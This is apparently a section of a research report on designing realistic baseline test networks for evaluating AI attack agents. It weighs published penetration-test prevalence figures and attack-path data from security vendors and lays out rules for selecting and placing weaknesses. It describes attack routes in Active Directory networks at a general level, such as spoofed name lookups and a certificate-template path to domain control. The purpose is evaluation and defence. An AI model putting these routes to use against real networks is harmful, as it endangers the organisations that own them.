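Vonahi Security sells software that attacks a client's network automatically, so it can run the same checks in every test. The company's *Top 10 Critical Pentest Findings* (2024) gives the percentage of its 3,000 most recent tests in which each weakness occurred. The ten percentages add up to about 260%, so they can't be shares of all findings.

The company published newer figures in an article it contributed to The Hacker News. In the table, mDNS, NBNS and LLMNR are fallback name-lookup protocols.

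| Weakness | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofable lookups through mDNS | 60.5% | 78.2% |
| Spoofable lookups through NBNS | 57.9% | 73.3% |
| Spoofable lookups through LLMNR | 52.0% | 65.5% |
| Spoofable lookups through false IPv6 settings | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| Outdated Windows systems | 14.3% | 24.9% |
| Login flaw in server-management hardware | 12.3% | 15.7% |
| Unpatched 2019 remote desktop flaw | 6.0% | 4.4% |
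| Shared local administrator password | 4.2% | Not in the top ten |
| Unpatched 2017 file-sharing flaw | 4.0% | 4.5% |

Help Net Security's *Automated network pentesting uncovers what traditional tests missed* explains that spoofable lookups are common because the protocols are on by default. For a Windows baseline, LLMNR and NBNS findings are probably more informative than mDNS findings, because mDNS also serves equipment such as screen-casting devices, and an evaluator learns little about the workstations from finding it on a conference-room display.

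Both editions found the LLMNR weakness in most tests, which is more useful to know than that the figure rose from 52% to 65.5%. The rise may be due to a change in Vonahi's clients or to its software getting better at detecting the protocol, rather than to networks getting worse.

The 4.2% figure for shared administrator passwords probably understates how common they are. It counts only tests in which Vonahi's software compromised a local administrator account and then found that the account worked on other machines. If the software never obtained such an account, it could not confirm a shared password.

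The weakness then disappeared from the 2025 list, where the last entry has a rate of 1.3%. Either fewer than 1.3% of tests found it, or Vonahi changed how it classified the finding. In both cases, companies may still have been sharing passwords.

According to the same article, half of the risks stem from misconfigurations, 30% from missing patches and 20% from weak passwords. These percentages seem to count entries on the top-ten list, which has five misconfigurations, three patching problems and two password problems. Weighted by how often each entry occurred, misconfigurations make up about 89% of the listed findings, missing patches 11% and weak passwords less than 1%. An evaluator who planted weaknesses using the 50–30–20 split would greatly overrepresent the two password problems, which involve database software that few networks in the tests had exposed.

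### Why 52% and 13.2% can both be right

*2020 Under the Hoodie Report Reveals Pen Testers’ Most-Loved Vulnerabilities*, from the security company Rapid7, puts spoofable LLMNR and NetBIOS (NBNS) lookups at 13.2%, much lower than Vonahi's 52% for LLMNR alone. One would expect Rapid7's figure to be higher because it covers both protocols.

Rapid7's data came from a survey of its testers about 206 engagements between June 2019 and June 2020. The engagements included internal network tests, external tests and attempts to trick employees. What the 13.2% is a percentage of is unclear in the article, but it can't be all 206 engagements, because 27 of 206 is 13.1% and 28 of 206 is 13.6%.

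Rapid7's figure for spoofable lookups may be a share of all findings rather than a share of tests. Its top three internal weaknesses were unsigned file-sharing traffic at 14%, spoofable lookups at 13.2% and crackable service account passwords at 10.8%. These percentages would all fit a total of 250 recorded findings, for example, with spoofable lookups accounting for 33. If those 33 came from 60 internal tests, the prevalence would be 55%, close to Vonahi's figure. The 250 and the 60 are guesses, but in CISA's data, too, a finding share of 12.6% is compatible with a prevalence of up to 60%.

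The companies also counted different events. Vonahi's software checks for the protocols in every test, while Rapid7's testers reported the weaknesses they found and used. A human tester who already controls the domain may never try the name lookups.

*Internal pentests results* (2020), from the security company Positive Technologies, shows how large this difference can be. It covers 23 internal tests from 2019. The testers found insecure auxiliary protocols, a group that includes the name lookups, at 94% of the companies where they analyzed network traffic. But they rarely attacked these protocols, because that might have disrupted the client's work. A count of successful attacks would therefore have made these protocols look rare.

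The weaknesses in a baseline should be chosen by how often they are present in real networks, since the AI agent will choose its own route. Figures on how often intruders exploit each weakness are more relevant to interpreting the result. According to the summary of CyberCX's report, real intruders tend to prefer stolen logins to attacks on name lookups or certificate services, which are easier to detect. An agent that isn't penalized for setting off alarms may use those attacks more often than today's intruders do.

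In the 2019 tests, Positive Technologies obtained logins through crackable service account passwords at 61% of the companies, a figure that is rarely reported. Its testers gained full control of all 23 networks, usually in about three days and once in ten minutes. They found the 2017 file-sharing flaw at 30% of the companies, while Vonahi later found it in only 4% to 4.5% of tests.

These figures are too old and too selective for a 2026 baseline. The company included only its "most informative" projects from clients who agreed to the use of their data, which may have excluded tests in which few attacks succeeded. Even if the 23 companies were a random sample, the 61% figure would have a margin of error of almost 20 percentage points.

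### How the data are biased

Organizations that pay for penetration tests aren't a random sample. Some take security unusually seriously, while others have just had an incident or need a report for an insurer, so the bias could go in either direction. CISA's sample isn't random either, because an organization has to ask for an assessment and be important enough to get one.

Repeat clients can also make the share of tests that find a weakness differ from the share of companies that have it. CyberCX averaged more than five engagements per customer over three years, and Vonahi ran over 10,000 tests in 2023 at just over 1,200 organizations, or about eight each. Suppose 20 companies test monthly and 80 test once a year. A weakness is present at 30% of the monthly testers and 70% of the yearly testers, and nobody fixes it during the year. It affects 62 of the 100 companies but appears in only 128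 of the 320 tests, or 40%. If the weakness were more common among the monthly testers, the share of tests would be too high instead.

Counting each organization once, using its latest test, would remove this distortion, but the published reports don't provide the breakdown needed to do this. An evaluator also can't assume that clients fix what the first test finds, because BreachLock reports that its clients had resolved only 4.3% of all findings.

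The limited scope of penetration tests mostly makes weaknesses look rarer than they are. CISA's teams look for the easiest way in, and a week on an internal network isn't long enough to examine every permission in a large organization. Positive Technologies also notes that penetration testing isn't meant to find every vulnerability. If testers didn't report a weakness, it may be absent or outside the agreed scope, or they may not have needed it because they had found another route.

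Automated checks can have the opposite problem: they may report a weakness that gives an intruder nothing useful. Vonahi defines a finding as something its software exploited, but its report doesn't show how many spoofable lookups produced a login that could be used on another machine. A strong password or required signing might have stopped the attack at the next step. The evaluator can use the figure to decide whether to leave the protocol on, but the protocol may not provide a complete route to the target.

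Differing severity ratings also make reports harder to compare. Vonahi rates LLMNR spoofing 9.8 out of 10, while Help Net Security notes that an ordinary vulnerability scan might rate it as low priority. A company that rates it low would leave it out of its count of severe findings, even if it detected the weakness in every network. An evaluator comparing two reports should therefore compare named weaknesses before severity categories.

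All the companies here sell security services, and their reports help them find customers. Vonahi, for example, argues that yearly tests aren't enough and sells software for monthly ones. The counts can still be true, but this sales motive affects which ones a company publishes and how it describes them. The 50–30–20 split, for instance, is memorable but provides little information about real networks. CISA has no product to sell, yet its figures are among the easiest to misread, so the denominator is worth checking even when a source has no sales motive.

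None of these sources shows which weaknesses occur together, and this is the most serious gap for a baseline. In Vonahi's 2025 figures, 65.5% of tests found spoofable LLMNR lookups and 24.9% found outdated Windows systems. The two could have occurred together in anywhere from 0% to 24.9% of tests. If they were independent, the figure would be about 16%, but weaknesses tend to occur together, so it is probably higher. A testing company could settle the question by using its existing records to publish how often each pair of weaknesses occurs together.

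Like DSIT's survey, these sources don't count individual machines, so even the best prevalence figure leaves the evaluator to decide how many machines should have the weakness.

The table lists the most useful figures for each of the eight weaknesses introduced at the start, and for default passwords. The year given is when the tests were done or, for Vonahi, the year of the report's edition.

| Weakness | Figure | Denominator | Year | Fitness for setting a baseline |
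|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofable name lookup (LLMNR) | 65.5% | Vonahi's automated tests, from The Hacker News | 2025 | Good starting point for presence; repeat clients may distort it |
| Spoofable name lookup | 12.6% | Successes at stealing logins recorded by CISA | Fiscal 2023 | Unfit as published; implies at most about 60% of assessments |
| Spoofable name lookup (LLMNR and NetBIOS) | 13.2% | Unclear in Rapid7's article | 2019–20 | Unfit |
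| Unsigned file-sharing traffic | 14% | Unclear in Rapid7's article | 2019–20 | Unfit; also predates Microsoft's newer defaults |
| Shared local administrator password | 4.2% | 3,000 automated tests by Vonahi Security | 2024 | Lower limit only |
| Crackable service account password | 61% | 23 companies tested by Positive Technologies | 2019 | Rough historical guide |
| Excessive permissions | None | None | None | Needs another source |
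| Faulty certificate services | Among the top three severe findings | Internal tests by CyberCX, from a summary of its report | 2025 | Supports inclusion but gives no rate |
| Outdated Windows systems | 24.9% | Vonahi's automated tests, from The Hacker News | 2025 | Usable for presence, not for the number of machines |
| Flat network layout | 47% | CyberCX's segmentation reviews with any severe finding, from a summary of its report | Probably 2023–25 | Weak guide; the finding need not be a flat layout |
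| Default passwords | 94.4% | Maritime organizations assessed by the Coast Guard, from CISA | Fiscal 2023 | Good for similar organizations; the group may be small |

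## What attack-path data show about how weaknesses connect

Prevalence figures help a designer decide which weaknesses a baseline network should have, but how hard the network is to attack also depends on where those weaknesses are. The same set of weaknesses can give an attacker no route to full control, one route or hundreds.

### One list of weaknesses, three networks

An attack graph represents a network as a set of users, groups and machines joined by one-way links. Each link means an intruder who controls the first item can use it to reach or control the second. A small example needs only three kinds of link: a user belongs to a group, a group has administrator rights on a machine, and a machine has a user logged in. The last counts as a link because an intruder who controls a machine can often act as anyone logged in there.

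Suppose a company has 12 servers and a sales group of 50 employees. The group has unneeded administrator rights on six of the servers, and a domain administrator has stayed logged in on six. An inventory would list the same weaknesses however these two sets of servers overlap, but the number of attack routes depends on the overlap.

| Servers with both weaknesses | Routes from one employee | Routes from all 50 employees |
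|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 50 |
| 6 | 6 | 300 |

Weaknesses are also more likely to overlap in a smaller network. If the two sets of six fall at random among 12 servers, they overlap in 923 of 924 arrangements. Among 600 servers, they overlap only about 6% of the time. Real placement isn't random, but a designer who copies a large company's weaknesses onto a handful of machines will probably create routes that the company doesn't have. GOAD, with ten kinds of weakness on five servers, has this problem.

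Permissions that people need for their jobs can also form part of an attack path. SpecterOps' *State of Attack Path Management* (2025) describes an engagement in which the firm's testers started with an ordinary employee's account. A faulty certificate template let them act as an administrator of the system that installs software on the company's computers. Through that system they reached the workstation of a backup engineer, who was logged in to a cloud backup service with its highest rights. The template is the only one of the eight weaknesses introduced at the start that appears in this path. A test network with the template but without the software-installation system and the engineer's login would be harder to attack.

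### Four measures to match

A designer can compare a test network with real ones on four measures.

The **share of users with a path** is the percentage of ordinary users from whom at least one path leads to full control. Some sources define full control as a domain administrator account. SpecterOps uses "Tier Zero", a wider set of accounts and machines that control everything else. In the example, 0% of sales employees have a path in the first network, and 100% do in the other two.

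**Number of separate paths.** A raw count of paths can be misleading because it grows quickly. SpecterOps illustrates this with cities that all have roads to one another. Three cities give 6 routes, five give 120 and ten give more than 3.6 million. These figures are too low because they include only routes that visit every city. Counting paths that have no link in common is more useful. By Menger's theorem, that number equals the smallest number of links a defender must remove to cut the user off from the target. In the third network, an employee has six paths, but they all share the same first link, membership in the sales group, so they count as only one separate path. If the company had given the employee the same rights directly, all six would be separate. Separate paths are the closest match to the routes in the earlier success formula.

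**Shortest path length** is the smallest number of links between a user and the target. In the example, it is three: group membership, administrator rights and the open login. Another tool might count fewer, since an intruder doesn't have to do anything to use a group membership. Lengths from different tools are therefore hard to compare.

**Number and position of choke points.** *ADSynth*, a 2024 paper by Nguyen, Falkner and Nguyen, calculates the percentage of shortest paths from ordinary users to domain administrators that pass through each account, group or machine. In the third network, the sales group scores 100% and each of the six servers about 17%. Securing a choke point next to the target can stop intruders from every department, while securing one near the foothold, such as the sales group, stops only intruders who start there.

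### What XM Cyber's data show

XM Cyber sells software that maps attack paths, and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, analyzes anonymized results from XM Cyber's customers. Cyentia Institute's *Navigating the Paths of Risk* (2023) summarizes the data from 2022, and XM Cyber's report of the same name (2024) covers 2023.

Both editions count "exposures". An exposure is one attack technique paired with one account, machine or other item it works on, so a server open to three techniques has three exposures.

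| Measure | 2022 data | 2023 data |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures found | Over 60 million | Over 40 million |
| Critical entities affected | 10 million | 11.5 million |
| Exposures in a typical organization | 11,000 | 15,000 |
| Exposures that are dead ends | 75% | 74% |
| Exposures on choke points | 2% | About 2% (1.5% before rounding) |
| Critical on-premises assets within three steps | 70% | 73% |
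| Organizations where an intruder can cross into the cloud | 71% | 70% |

The 2024 edition appears to be the latest full one. In its review of 2025, XM Cyber repeated the 74% figure and attributed it to "thousands of environments", but the number of organizations sampled may be much smaller. The 2024 edition doesn't give that number, but the percentages of organizations in its lists of attack techniques fit whole numbers out of 162. For example, 85.8% is 139 organizations and 6.17% is 10. The millions of exposures therefore probably come from about 162 customers. Even if those customers were a random sample, a figure such as 70% of organizations would have a margin of error of about seven points.

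Accounts of the studies also conflict. SecurityWeek's *Most Attack Paths Are Dead Ends, but 2% Lead to Critical Assets* gives 20 million entities for the 2022 data, whereas XM Cyber's own page and Cyentia both give 10 million. The SecurityWeek headline also wrongly describes 2% of exposures as 2% of attack paths. In the 2024 edition, a chart label gives the share of exposures that don't lead to critical assets as 98%, but the text gives 74%. The lower figure is more plausible, because an exposure can lie on a path to a critical asset without being at a choke point.

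If about three quarters of exposures lead nowhere, a test network where every planted weakness helps the attacker is unusual. A designer who plants ten exposures along a route would need about 28 more that lead nowhere to match the 74%. Plain decoy machines, such as those in AgentCyberRange, don't count toward the 28 unless they have weaknesses of their own.

The 2% figure is a poor target for any single network because organizations differ so much. In the quarter of customers with the best security scores, XM Cyber found a median of 5,100 exposures and a choke-point ratio of 0.33%. In the worst quarter, the figures were 30,000 and 7.7%. If the ratio is a share of exposures, as the report's text suggests, that is roughly 17 choke points in the best quarter and 2,300 in the worst. The proportion of exposures that threaten critical assets was 21 times as high in energy companies as in financial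 firms. XM Cyber thinks this is partly because energy companies tend to have flat networks.

Paths to critical assets are often short. In the 2023 data, an intruder could reach 62% of critical on-premises assets in one step, 65% in two, 73% in three and 80% in four. But a critical asset is anything essential to the business, such as a customer database, and controlling it may not give an intruder control of the domain. So the figures are more relevant to a test where the agent has to steal data than to one where it has to obtain a domain administrator account.

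Patching would close few of these paths. Software flaws made up less than 1% of all exposures in 2023 and 11% of the exposures that threatened critical assets. Almost all the weaknesses in RangeFactory's networks are software flaws, so these networks leave out most of the links that XM Cyber found.

### How many machines and accounts

The same report helps estimate how many machines should have a weakness, which penetration-test statistics don't show. In 24% of organizations, the same local login worked on more than 10% of devices, probably because IT staff had copied one installation to all of them. About 5% of Active Directory users had logins stored on machines where an intruder might find them, and one in five of those users had administrator rights on at least 100 devices. In a company with 1,000 users, that would be about 50 users with stored logins, including about ten with those administrator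 rights.

XM Cyber also measured endpoint detection, which DSIT's published list of controls doesn't include. In 2023, 91% of organizations had it, and it covered 72% of devices on average (74% of workstations and 67% of servers). A year earlier, 38% of firms ran it on fewer than half their devices, according to Cyentia Institute's *2023 Navigating the Paths of Risk* (2023).

However, a test network with endpoint detection on 72% of its machines would resemble few of these organizations. In the 2024 edition's chart, about 65% of them have more than 80% coverage and about 21% have less than 20%. Two test networks, one with nearly complete coverage and one with almost none, would represent the group better. The gaps in the nearly complete network should be mostly on servers.

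### From 0.02% of users to 70%

Published figures for the share of users with a path to full control differ widely. The *BloodHound Enterprise Data Sheet* (2025) from SpecterOps, which makes the BloodHound software for drawing attack graphs, puts the average at over 70% of users in an Active Directory domain. In the university network that Nguyen and colleagues studied, the share was about 0.02%, or roughly six of 30,000 users.

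A third source falls somewhere between them. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the telecom company's annual report on data breaches, includes an analysis of how intruders gain more rights. Fruge (2026), who works for XM Cyber, reports in *The 2026 Verizon DBIR Stopped Asking How Attackers Get in* that in 16% of the organizations Verizon mapped, an intruder with few rights had at least an 80% chance of reaching a key administrator account. His article doesn't describe the other 84%.

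The sources measure different groups and define the target differently, but a single link can also sharply change the share of users with an attack path. If a harmful link starts from a group that contains everyone, nearly every user has a path. SpecterOps has seen networks in which all domain users were local administrators on every workstation, in some cases for years without anyone noticing. Removing that one link may reduce the share almost to zero. An average of 70% could therefore combine domains where nearly everyone has a path with domains where hardly anyone does. If so, a test network in which 70% of users have a path would not represent either kind of domain.

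The share of accounts with an attack path also affects the choice of foothold. In the university's network, an agent starting from a randomly chosen account would have a path about 2 times in 10,000. An evaluator can still test a control there by starting the agent from one of the six exposed accounts, but the result would apply only to a very rare starting position.

### What SpecterOps measured and what it illustrated

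Most of SpecterOps's 2025 report consists of essays, case studies and stories from engagements, which explain how attack paths form but don't show how often. The most relevant measurement for a baseline comes from a 2024 analysis of the links between Active Directory and the cloud. It found that all the environments it covered synchronized accounts that held privileged cloud roles, and 70% synchronized accounts that held the highest roles.

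*The Risk of Identity Attack Paths*, a Cyber Defense Magazine article by SpecterOps's chief strategist, Jared Atkinson, describes the 70% figure more precisely. In 70% of randomly sampled environments, regular on-premises accounts were linked to top cloud roles such as Global Administrator, which controls a company's whole Entra ID system. An intruder who takes over such an account may also gain control of the cloud, depending on how the company has connected its on-premises and cloud logins.

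Neither source gives the size of the sample or the population it came from. The 70% figure would have a margin of error of about 28 percentage points if it came from ten environments, and about nine if it came from 100. It is a reason to include this link in a baseline for companies that use both systems, but it doesn't show how easily an intruder could reach the linked account.

Atkinson also writes that cutting one choke point removes 17,000 attack paths on average, but removing paths doesn't always protect anyone. In the third example network, fixing five of the six servers removes 250 of the 300 paths, yet every sales employee can still reach the domain administrator's account.

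SpecterOps's newer publication (2026) is a survey of more than 500 decision-makers about their use of attack-path software, so it doesn't update these measurements.

### Synthetic Active Directory graphs

Companies rarely publish their attack graphs, because a graph would show intruders which routes to take. Researchers therefore generate artificial ones. Two older tools, DBCreator and ADSimulator, assign permissions largely at random. Nguyen and colleagues built ADSynth, which generates a network organized the way administrators are supposed to organize one, then adds mistakes.

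ADSynth first creates departments, groups, users and machines and sorts them into tiers by importance. It then adds permissions and logins that respect the tiers, so ordinary staff can't control important servers. Finally, it adds two kinds of mistakes, each at a rate the designer sets. Some users log in to machines in a less protected tier, and some ordinary users receive rights over more important machines.

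The researchers compared the results with one real university's graph, which has about 100,000 items and 1.2 million links. The table shows their "secure" setting, which has few mistakes, beside graphs from ADSimulator.

| Measure | University | ADSynth, secure setting | ADSimulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths through the busiest choke point | Over 80% | Over 80% | 20–40% |
| Links to remove, using the GoodHound tool | Similar to ADSynth | 29 | About 600 |
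| Links to remove, using a second algorithm | Similar to ADSynth | No more than 2 | About 8 |

The last two rows differ because the methods choose links differently, but both show that the university's paths ran through a few choke points, while ADSimulator's random permissions spread its paths out. Using ADSimulator's graph as a template would therefore make controls on single accounts look less valuable than they would be at this university.

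ADSynth also matched the university's 0.02% share of users with a path, but this is weak evidence because the designer can raise or lower that share by changing the two rates of mistakes. The choke-point match is stronger evidence, but it comes from one university, which can't represent hospitals or manufacturers. With more mistakes, ADSynth's own graphs had no significant choke points.

Logins in the synthetic graph matched the university's poorly. Most people at the university used one or two machines, whereas the 30 most active users in the synthetic graph were each logged in to more than 17. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch, which matters for lateral movement because each extra login is another link an intruder might use. *Optimizing Cyber Response Time on Temporal Active Directory Networks Using Decoys* (2024) partly addresses the problem by replacing the artificial logins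 in generated graphs with records of real ones, which also lets the links change over time.

The older generators remain in use. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) tests its methods on graphs from both. One of these graphs, tuned to resemble a real university, has 137,207 items and 1,410,679 links. The paper keeps only group memberships, administrator rights and logins, so faulty certificate templates and unsigned traffic can't be part of any path.

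A graph also has to be turned into a working network before an AI agent can attack it. SpecterOps' *LudusHound* (2025) describes a tool that builds a working lab from a real network's BloodHound data, including its nested groups and excessive permissions. A designer might be able to build a lab from a synthetic graph in the same way, because ADSynth's output can be loaded into BloodHound. Neither source reports trying this.

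### Paths that fail and paths that are missing

The figures from XM Cyber and SpecterOps cover organizations that bought or tried attack-path software. Some may have done so because their networks were in poor condition, and others may already have used it to fix their worst problems. Both firms also benefit if attack paths look common and choke points look easy to fix.

Some paths in the graph don't work in practice. BloodHound used to treat trust between domains as a usable link for an intruder, which often produced false paths. SpecterOps still counts trust between domains in the same forest, because an intruder who controls one of them can take over the others. It no longer counts trust between separate forests unless a company has weakened the default protections, because being able to log in to another forest doesn't by itself give an intruder control of anything there. Other paths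 depend on a user being logged in and disappear when that user logs off.

Firewalls can block a path that permissions allow. Zero Networks' *80% of Enterprise Servers Are Wide Open Once Attackers Get Inside* (2026) covers 312 enterprise environments over one month. An intruder could connect to about 80% of servers from anywhere inside the network. If each of three servers on a path independently has an 80% chance of being reachable, all three are reachable only 51% of the time. Reachable servers probably cluster in the same companies, so the real figure is likely higher in some networks and much lower in others. Zero Networks sells products that restrict these connections, so it too has an interest in the result.

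Graphs also omit routes that an agent could use. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the attacker read a new administrator password in a monitoring system's records, a route that a graph of Active Directory permissions wouldn't have shown. Other routes are missing until a vendor adds them. BloodHound had three kinds of item and a few kinds of link in 2016, and now has more than 30 kinds of item and 130 kinds of link. SpecterOps' *Hybrid Attack Paths, New Views* (2024) announced support for paths that cross between Active Directory and the cloud. After the firm added those links, some environments that had shown no path to a domain administrator showed many, although the networks hadn't changed.

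SpecterOps's 2025 report describes another added kind of link, for attacks that exploit unsigned traffic. These links start from the group of all users who can log in, so one vulnerable Tier Zero machine can give 100% of users a path to Tier Zero. To match a published figure, a designer therefore has to graph the test network with the same kinds of link as the source. Otherwise, a network that matches the university's 0.02% on an older version of the software could show 100% on the current one.

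## Selecting the weaknesses, with a worked example

With a group of organizations, some prevalence figures and a set of path measures, a designer can choose the weaknesses. The procedure has six steps:

1. List every weakness that the group might have, without looking at the controls under test.
2. Attach a prevalence to each one, with a grade for how far to trust it.
3. Group the weaknesses that share a cause and so tend to occur together.
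4. Draw several networks with different weaknesses, instead of building one.
5. Place the weaknesses on particular machines and accounts, and check that the path measures look realistic.
6. Record every choice before any agent runs.

Results from CIDeX 2025, a Singaporean defense exercise, suggest that asking experienced people whether a network looks real is a weak test of realism. *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two attack scenarios that human experts had written for the exercise with two that AI had assembled. The human scenarios used 2 software flaws and 24 other techniques, and the AI scenarios used 5 flaws and 9 other techniques. The 75 defenders who rated them found both kinds almost equally believable, with a difference of 0.03 on a seven-point scale. This evidence is indirect, because the defenders saw the traces of each attack rather than a list of weaknesses,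 but it suggests that people can find quite different mixes of flaws and other techniques convincing.

### The example company

The office IT part of the same exercise is a convenient size for a worked example. It has 46 machines: 4 Linux servers, 7 Windows servers, 30 Windows clients and 5 network appliances. They are split into four compartments, one each for outward-facing servers, internal servers, ordinary users and administrators. The organizers built it to train defenders, so it is a template for size and layout but not evidence of which weaknesses companies have.

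Here, "mid-sized" means 50 to 249 employees, which is how the UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) defines medium businesses. If every employee had one computer, a network with 30 clients would belong to a company below that range. The example is therefore a food manufacturer with 60 employees, half of whom work at a computer.

Data on other "mid-sized" companies could mislead the designer. BetaNews' *Persistent security gaps found in hybrid identity systems* gives average scores from a free tool that checks Active Directory. Organizations with up to 500 employees averaged 68 out of 100, those with at least 10,000 averaged 73, and the overall average was 61. If every organization counts equally, those in between must average less than 61. The food manufacturer belongs with the smallest organizations in these data, so borrowing figures from a company with 2,000 employees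 would probably give its baseline too many weaknesses.

The agent starts with a valid login on an ordinary employee's workstation and has to obtain a domain administrator account. If it started outside the network, the result would also depend on whether it could break in. When Tung and colleagues ran two AI attack tools on the exercise network, using a model from September 2025, neither reached lateral movement in three runs. Current models would probably do better, but giving the agent a login means the test doesn't rely on that.

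### Candidates and their figures

The candidate list starts with the eight weaknesses introduced at the beginning, plus default passwords. It also includes variants from test reports, such as the four kinds of spoofable name lookup.

It makes sense to group these four into one family, because they give an intruder much the same thing, but to list them separately within it, because companies fix them differently. According to The Hacker News' *Network Pentest Findings* (2025), one Windows policy turns off LLMNR lookups and can often turn off mDNS too. NBNS needs its own setting, and protection against false IPv6 settings belongs partly on the network switches.

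Each candidate then gets a grade:

- A: a measured share of organizations in the group that the baseline represents.
- B: a measured share of similar organizations, or of tests.
- C: an old figure, a very small sample, or only an upper or lower limit.
- D: no usable figure.

Nothing in the example gets an A, because the published figures come from the clients of security companies, not from a sample of food manufacturers with 60 employees.

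Some recent, precise-looking figures get a D. TechTarget's *Top 10 vulnerabilities attackers exploited most in 2025* (2026) summarizes more than 250 penetration tests and puts misconfigurations at 58% of vulnerabilities. That is the share of findings in a whole category, so the designer can't use it to decide how many networks should have any particular misconfiguration. Rapid7's (2020) figure of 14% for unsigned file-sharing traffic also gets a D because its denominator is unclear.

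### How often common weaknesses occur together

A designer might now plant every weakness that about half of networks have. Each choice seems reasonable, but the combination may be rare.

Vonahi Security's 2024 figures for the four lookup weaknesses are 60.5%, 57.9%, 52.0% and 48.0% of tests. If the weaknesses were independent, all four would occur together in:

0.605 × 0.579 × 0.520 × 0.480 = 8.7% of tests

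The published figures don't show whether the four weaknesses occur independently, but they do limit how often all four can occur together. If there were 1,000 tests, only 480 would have found the rarest weakness, so at most 480 could have found all four. The weaknesses would have been absent from 395, 421, 480 and 520 tests, a total of 1,816 absences. That is enough for every test to lack at least one weakness, so possibly no test found all four.

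In general:

highest possible share = the smallest single prevalence

lowest possible share = the sum of the prevalences − (number of weaknesses − 1), or zero if that is negative

For these four, the true share could be anything from 0% to 48%. With the newer figures in The Hacker News, it would be 18.7% if the weaknesses were independent, and could be anything from 0% to 49.9% without that assumption. The lower limit is sometimes useful, because in the same figures the three most common lookup weaknesses, at 78.2%, 73.3% and 65.5%, must occur together in at least 17% of tests.

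The true figure is probably higher than the one that assumes the weaknesses are independent, because they share causes. Help Net Security notes that these protocols are on by default, so a company where nobody has reviewed the defaults is likely to have several of them. An administrator who follows a hardening guide may turn off several together. Scans of the public internet add weak evidence, since networks with one visible misconfiguration are somewhat more likely to have others.

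To see how much this could matter, suppose half of networks are neglected and have the four weaknesses at rates of 90%, 88%, 82% and 76%. The other half are maintained and have them at rates of 31%, 27.8%, 22% and 20%. The averages still match Vonahi's figures, and within each half the weaknesses are independent. The table compares this invented case with the others.

| Assumption | Networks with all four | Networks with none |
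|---|---|---|
| As little overlap as possible | 0% | 0% |
| Independent | 8.7% | 4.2% |
| Half neglected, half maintained | 24.9% | 15.6% |
| As much overlap as possible | 48.0% | 39.5% |

Shared causes make it more common for a network to have all of the weaknesses or none of them, so a designer who draws each weakness independently will produce too few networks of either kind.

In every row, the average network has about 2.2 of the four weaknesses, because the average is the sum of the prevalences. A network with all four has nearly twice as many, and even with the greatest possible overlap, fewer than half of networks would have them all.

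A network with all four weaknesses would also make some controls look useless. If an evaluator turns off only LLMNR, the agent can still use the other three. If the weaknesses occur independently, about 9% of networks with the LLMNR weakness have none of the others, and turning off LLMNR there would remove the only weakness of this kind.

### Three selection rules

The simplest rule is to include every weakness whose prevalence is above a threshold, such as 50%. It needs only one network, and designers with the same data will choose the same weaknesses. But a small difference in prevalence can determine whether a weakness is always present or always absent. False IPv6 settings, at 49.9% in the newer figures, would be left out. LLMNR lookups, at 65.5%, would always be present. An evaluator who took the result as an average for the group would therefore overstate the value of turning them off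 by about half.

A threshold can also leave out too many weaknesses. If a group has ten possible weaknesses, each with a prevalence of 40%, the average network has four of them, but a designer using a threshold above 40% would plant none.

Sampling in proportion to prevalence avoids this. A weakness with a prevalence of 60% appears in about six of ten networks, and the average result across the ten estimates the control's population effect. This requires building and testing ten networks instead of one. It also depends on how weaknesses occur together, which the designer usually has to guess. If a weakness with a prevalence of 65.5% is drawn separately for each of ten networks, it will usually appear in anywhere from four to nine of them, so it is better to fix the total at seven and choose those networks at random.

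Copying one real, assessed network reproduces its actual combination of weaknesses, so nobody has to estimate how often, for example, shared passwords accompany old servers. It also keeps each weakness in its real position in the network. This is the best rule for a company that wants to test controls for its own use.

For anyone else, one network is too small a sample to generalize from. In the university network that Nguyen and colleagues studied, about 0.02% of users had a path to full control. A designer who copied that network would reach very different conclusions from one who copied a network where 70% of users had one.

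Copies can also be incomplete. SpecterOps' LudusHound can rebuild a company's directory in a lab within a couple of hours, but its user chooses which computers to create as working machines. When it was released in July 2025, it did not support certificate services or the system that installs software across a company, so it could not have reproduced SpecterOps' own example of an attack path that used both.

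Sampling is the best of the three methods for a baseline that represents a group. The threshold rule is good enough for a first trial of the equipment. If a testing company shared 20 anonymized networks, copying all 20 would probably be better than sampling from published percentages, because the copies would preserve how the weaknesses occur together.

### Rare weaknesses and missing figures

Some rare weaknesses are severe. The 2017 file-sharing flaw appeared in only 4.5% of Vonahi's newer tests, but it gives an intruder full control of a machine without a login. A designer who plants it in every network makes it about 22 times as common as it was in those tests. If the designer instead builds ten networks and selects weaknesses in proportion to their prevalence, the flaw will probably not appear in any of them.

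The solution is to test the flaw separately and weight the result by the flaw's prevalence. The evaluator adds the flaw to a copy of one of the ten networks and measures the effect of the control that closes it. If patching lowers the agent's success by 50 points in that copy, its effect across the population through this flaw is 0.045 × 50, or about 2.3 points.

Leaving a single rare weakness out of the main set has little effect on the results for other controls. Suppose another control lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points in ordinary networks but has no effect in the 4.5% of networks where the rare weakness offers an easier route. The true average reduction is 0.955 × 20, or 19.1 points, so an evaluator who ignored the weakness would overstate it by less than one point.

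Leaving out all rare weaknesses is worse. If there are 20 of them, each independently present in 4% of networks, about 56% of networks have at least one. To allow for this, the designer can give about half of the networks one randomly chosen rare weakness from the list.

Leaving out a weakness because it has no prevalence data amounts to assuming a prevalence of zero, which is often the least plausible value. For example, there is no usable rate for excessive permissions, but government assessors keep finding them in large organizations. Assuming a prevalence of 50% is no more neutral, since it is still a guess.

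An evaluator can instead test a low and a high prevalence. If requiring signed traffic lowers success by 20 points in networks that accept unsigned traffic, it lowers success across all networks by 4 points when 20% of them accept unsigned traffic and by 16 points when 80% do. If this control ranks above the others at both values, the missing figure doesn't affect its rank, but if it ranks first at one value and last at the other, the ranking depends on the unpublished figure.

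The same check is necessary for weaknesses that none of the tested controls closes, because they can provide other routes to the target.

### Drawing and placing

The designer draws ten networks for the food manufacturer and assumes an even split, with five neglected and five maintained. In the UK government's survey, 30% of medium and large businesses said they followed the Cyber Essentials scheme, which might justify only three maintained networks. But a company could follow the scheme and still have certificate templates that nobody has reviewed. Repeating the analysis with three maintained and seven neglected networks would show whether the split affects the results.

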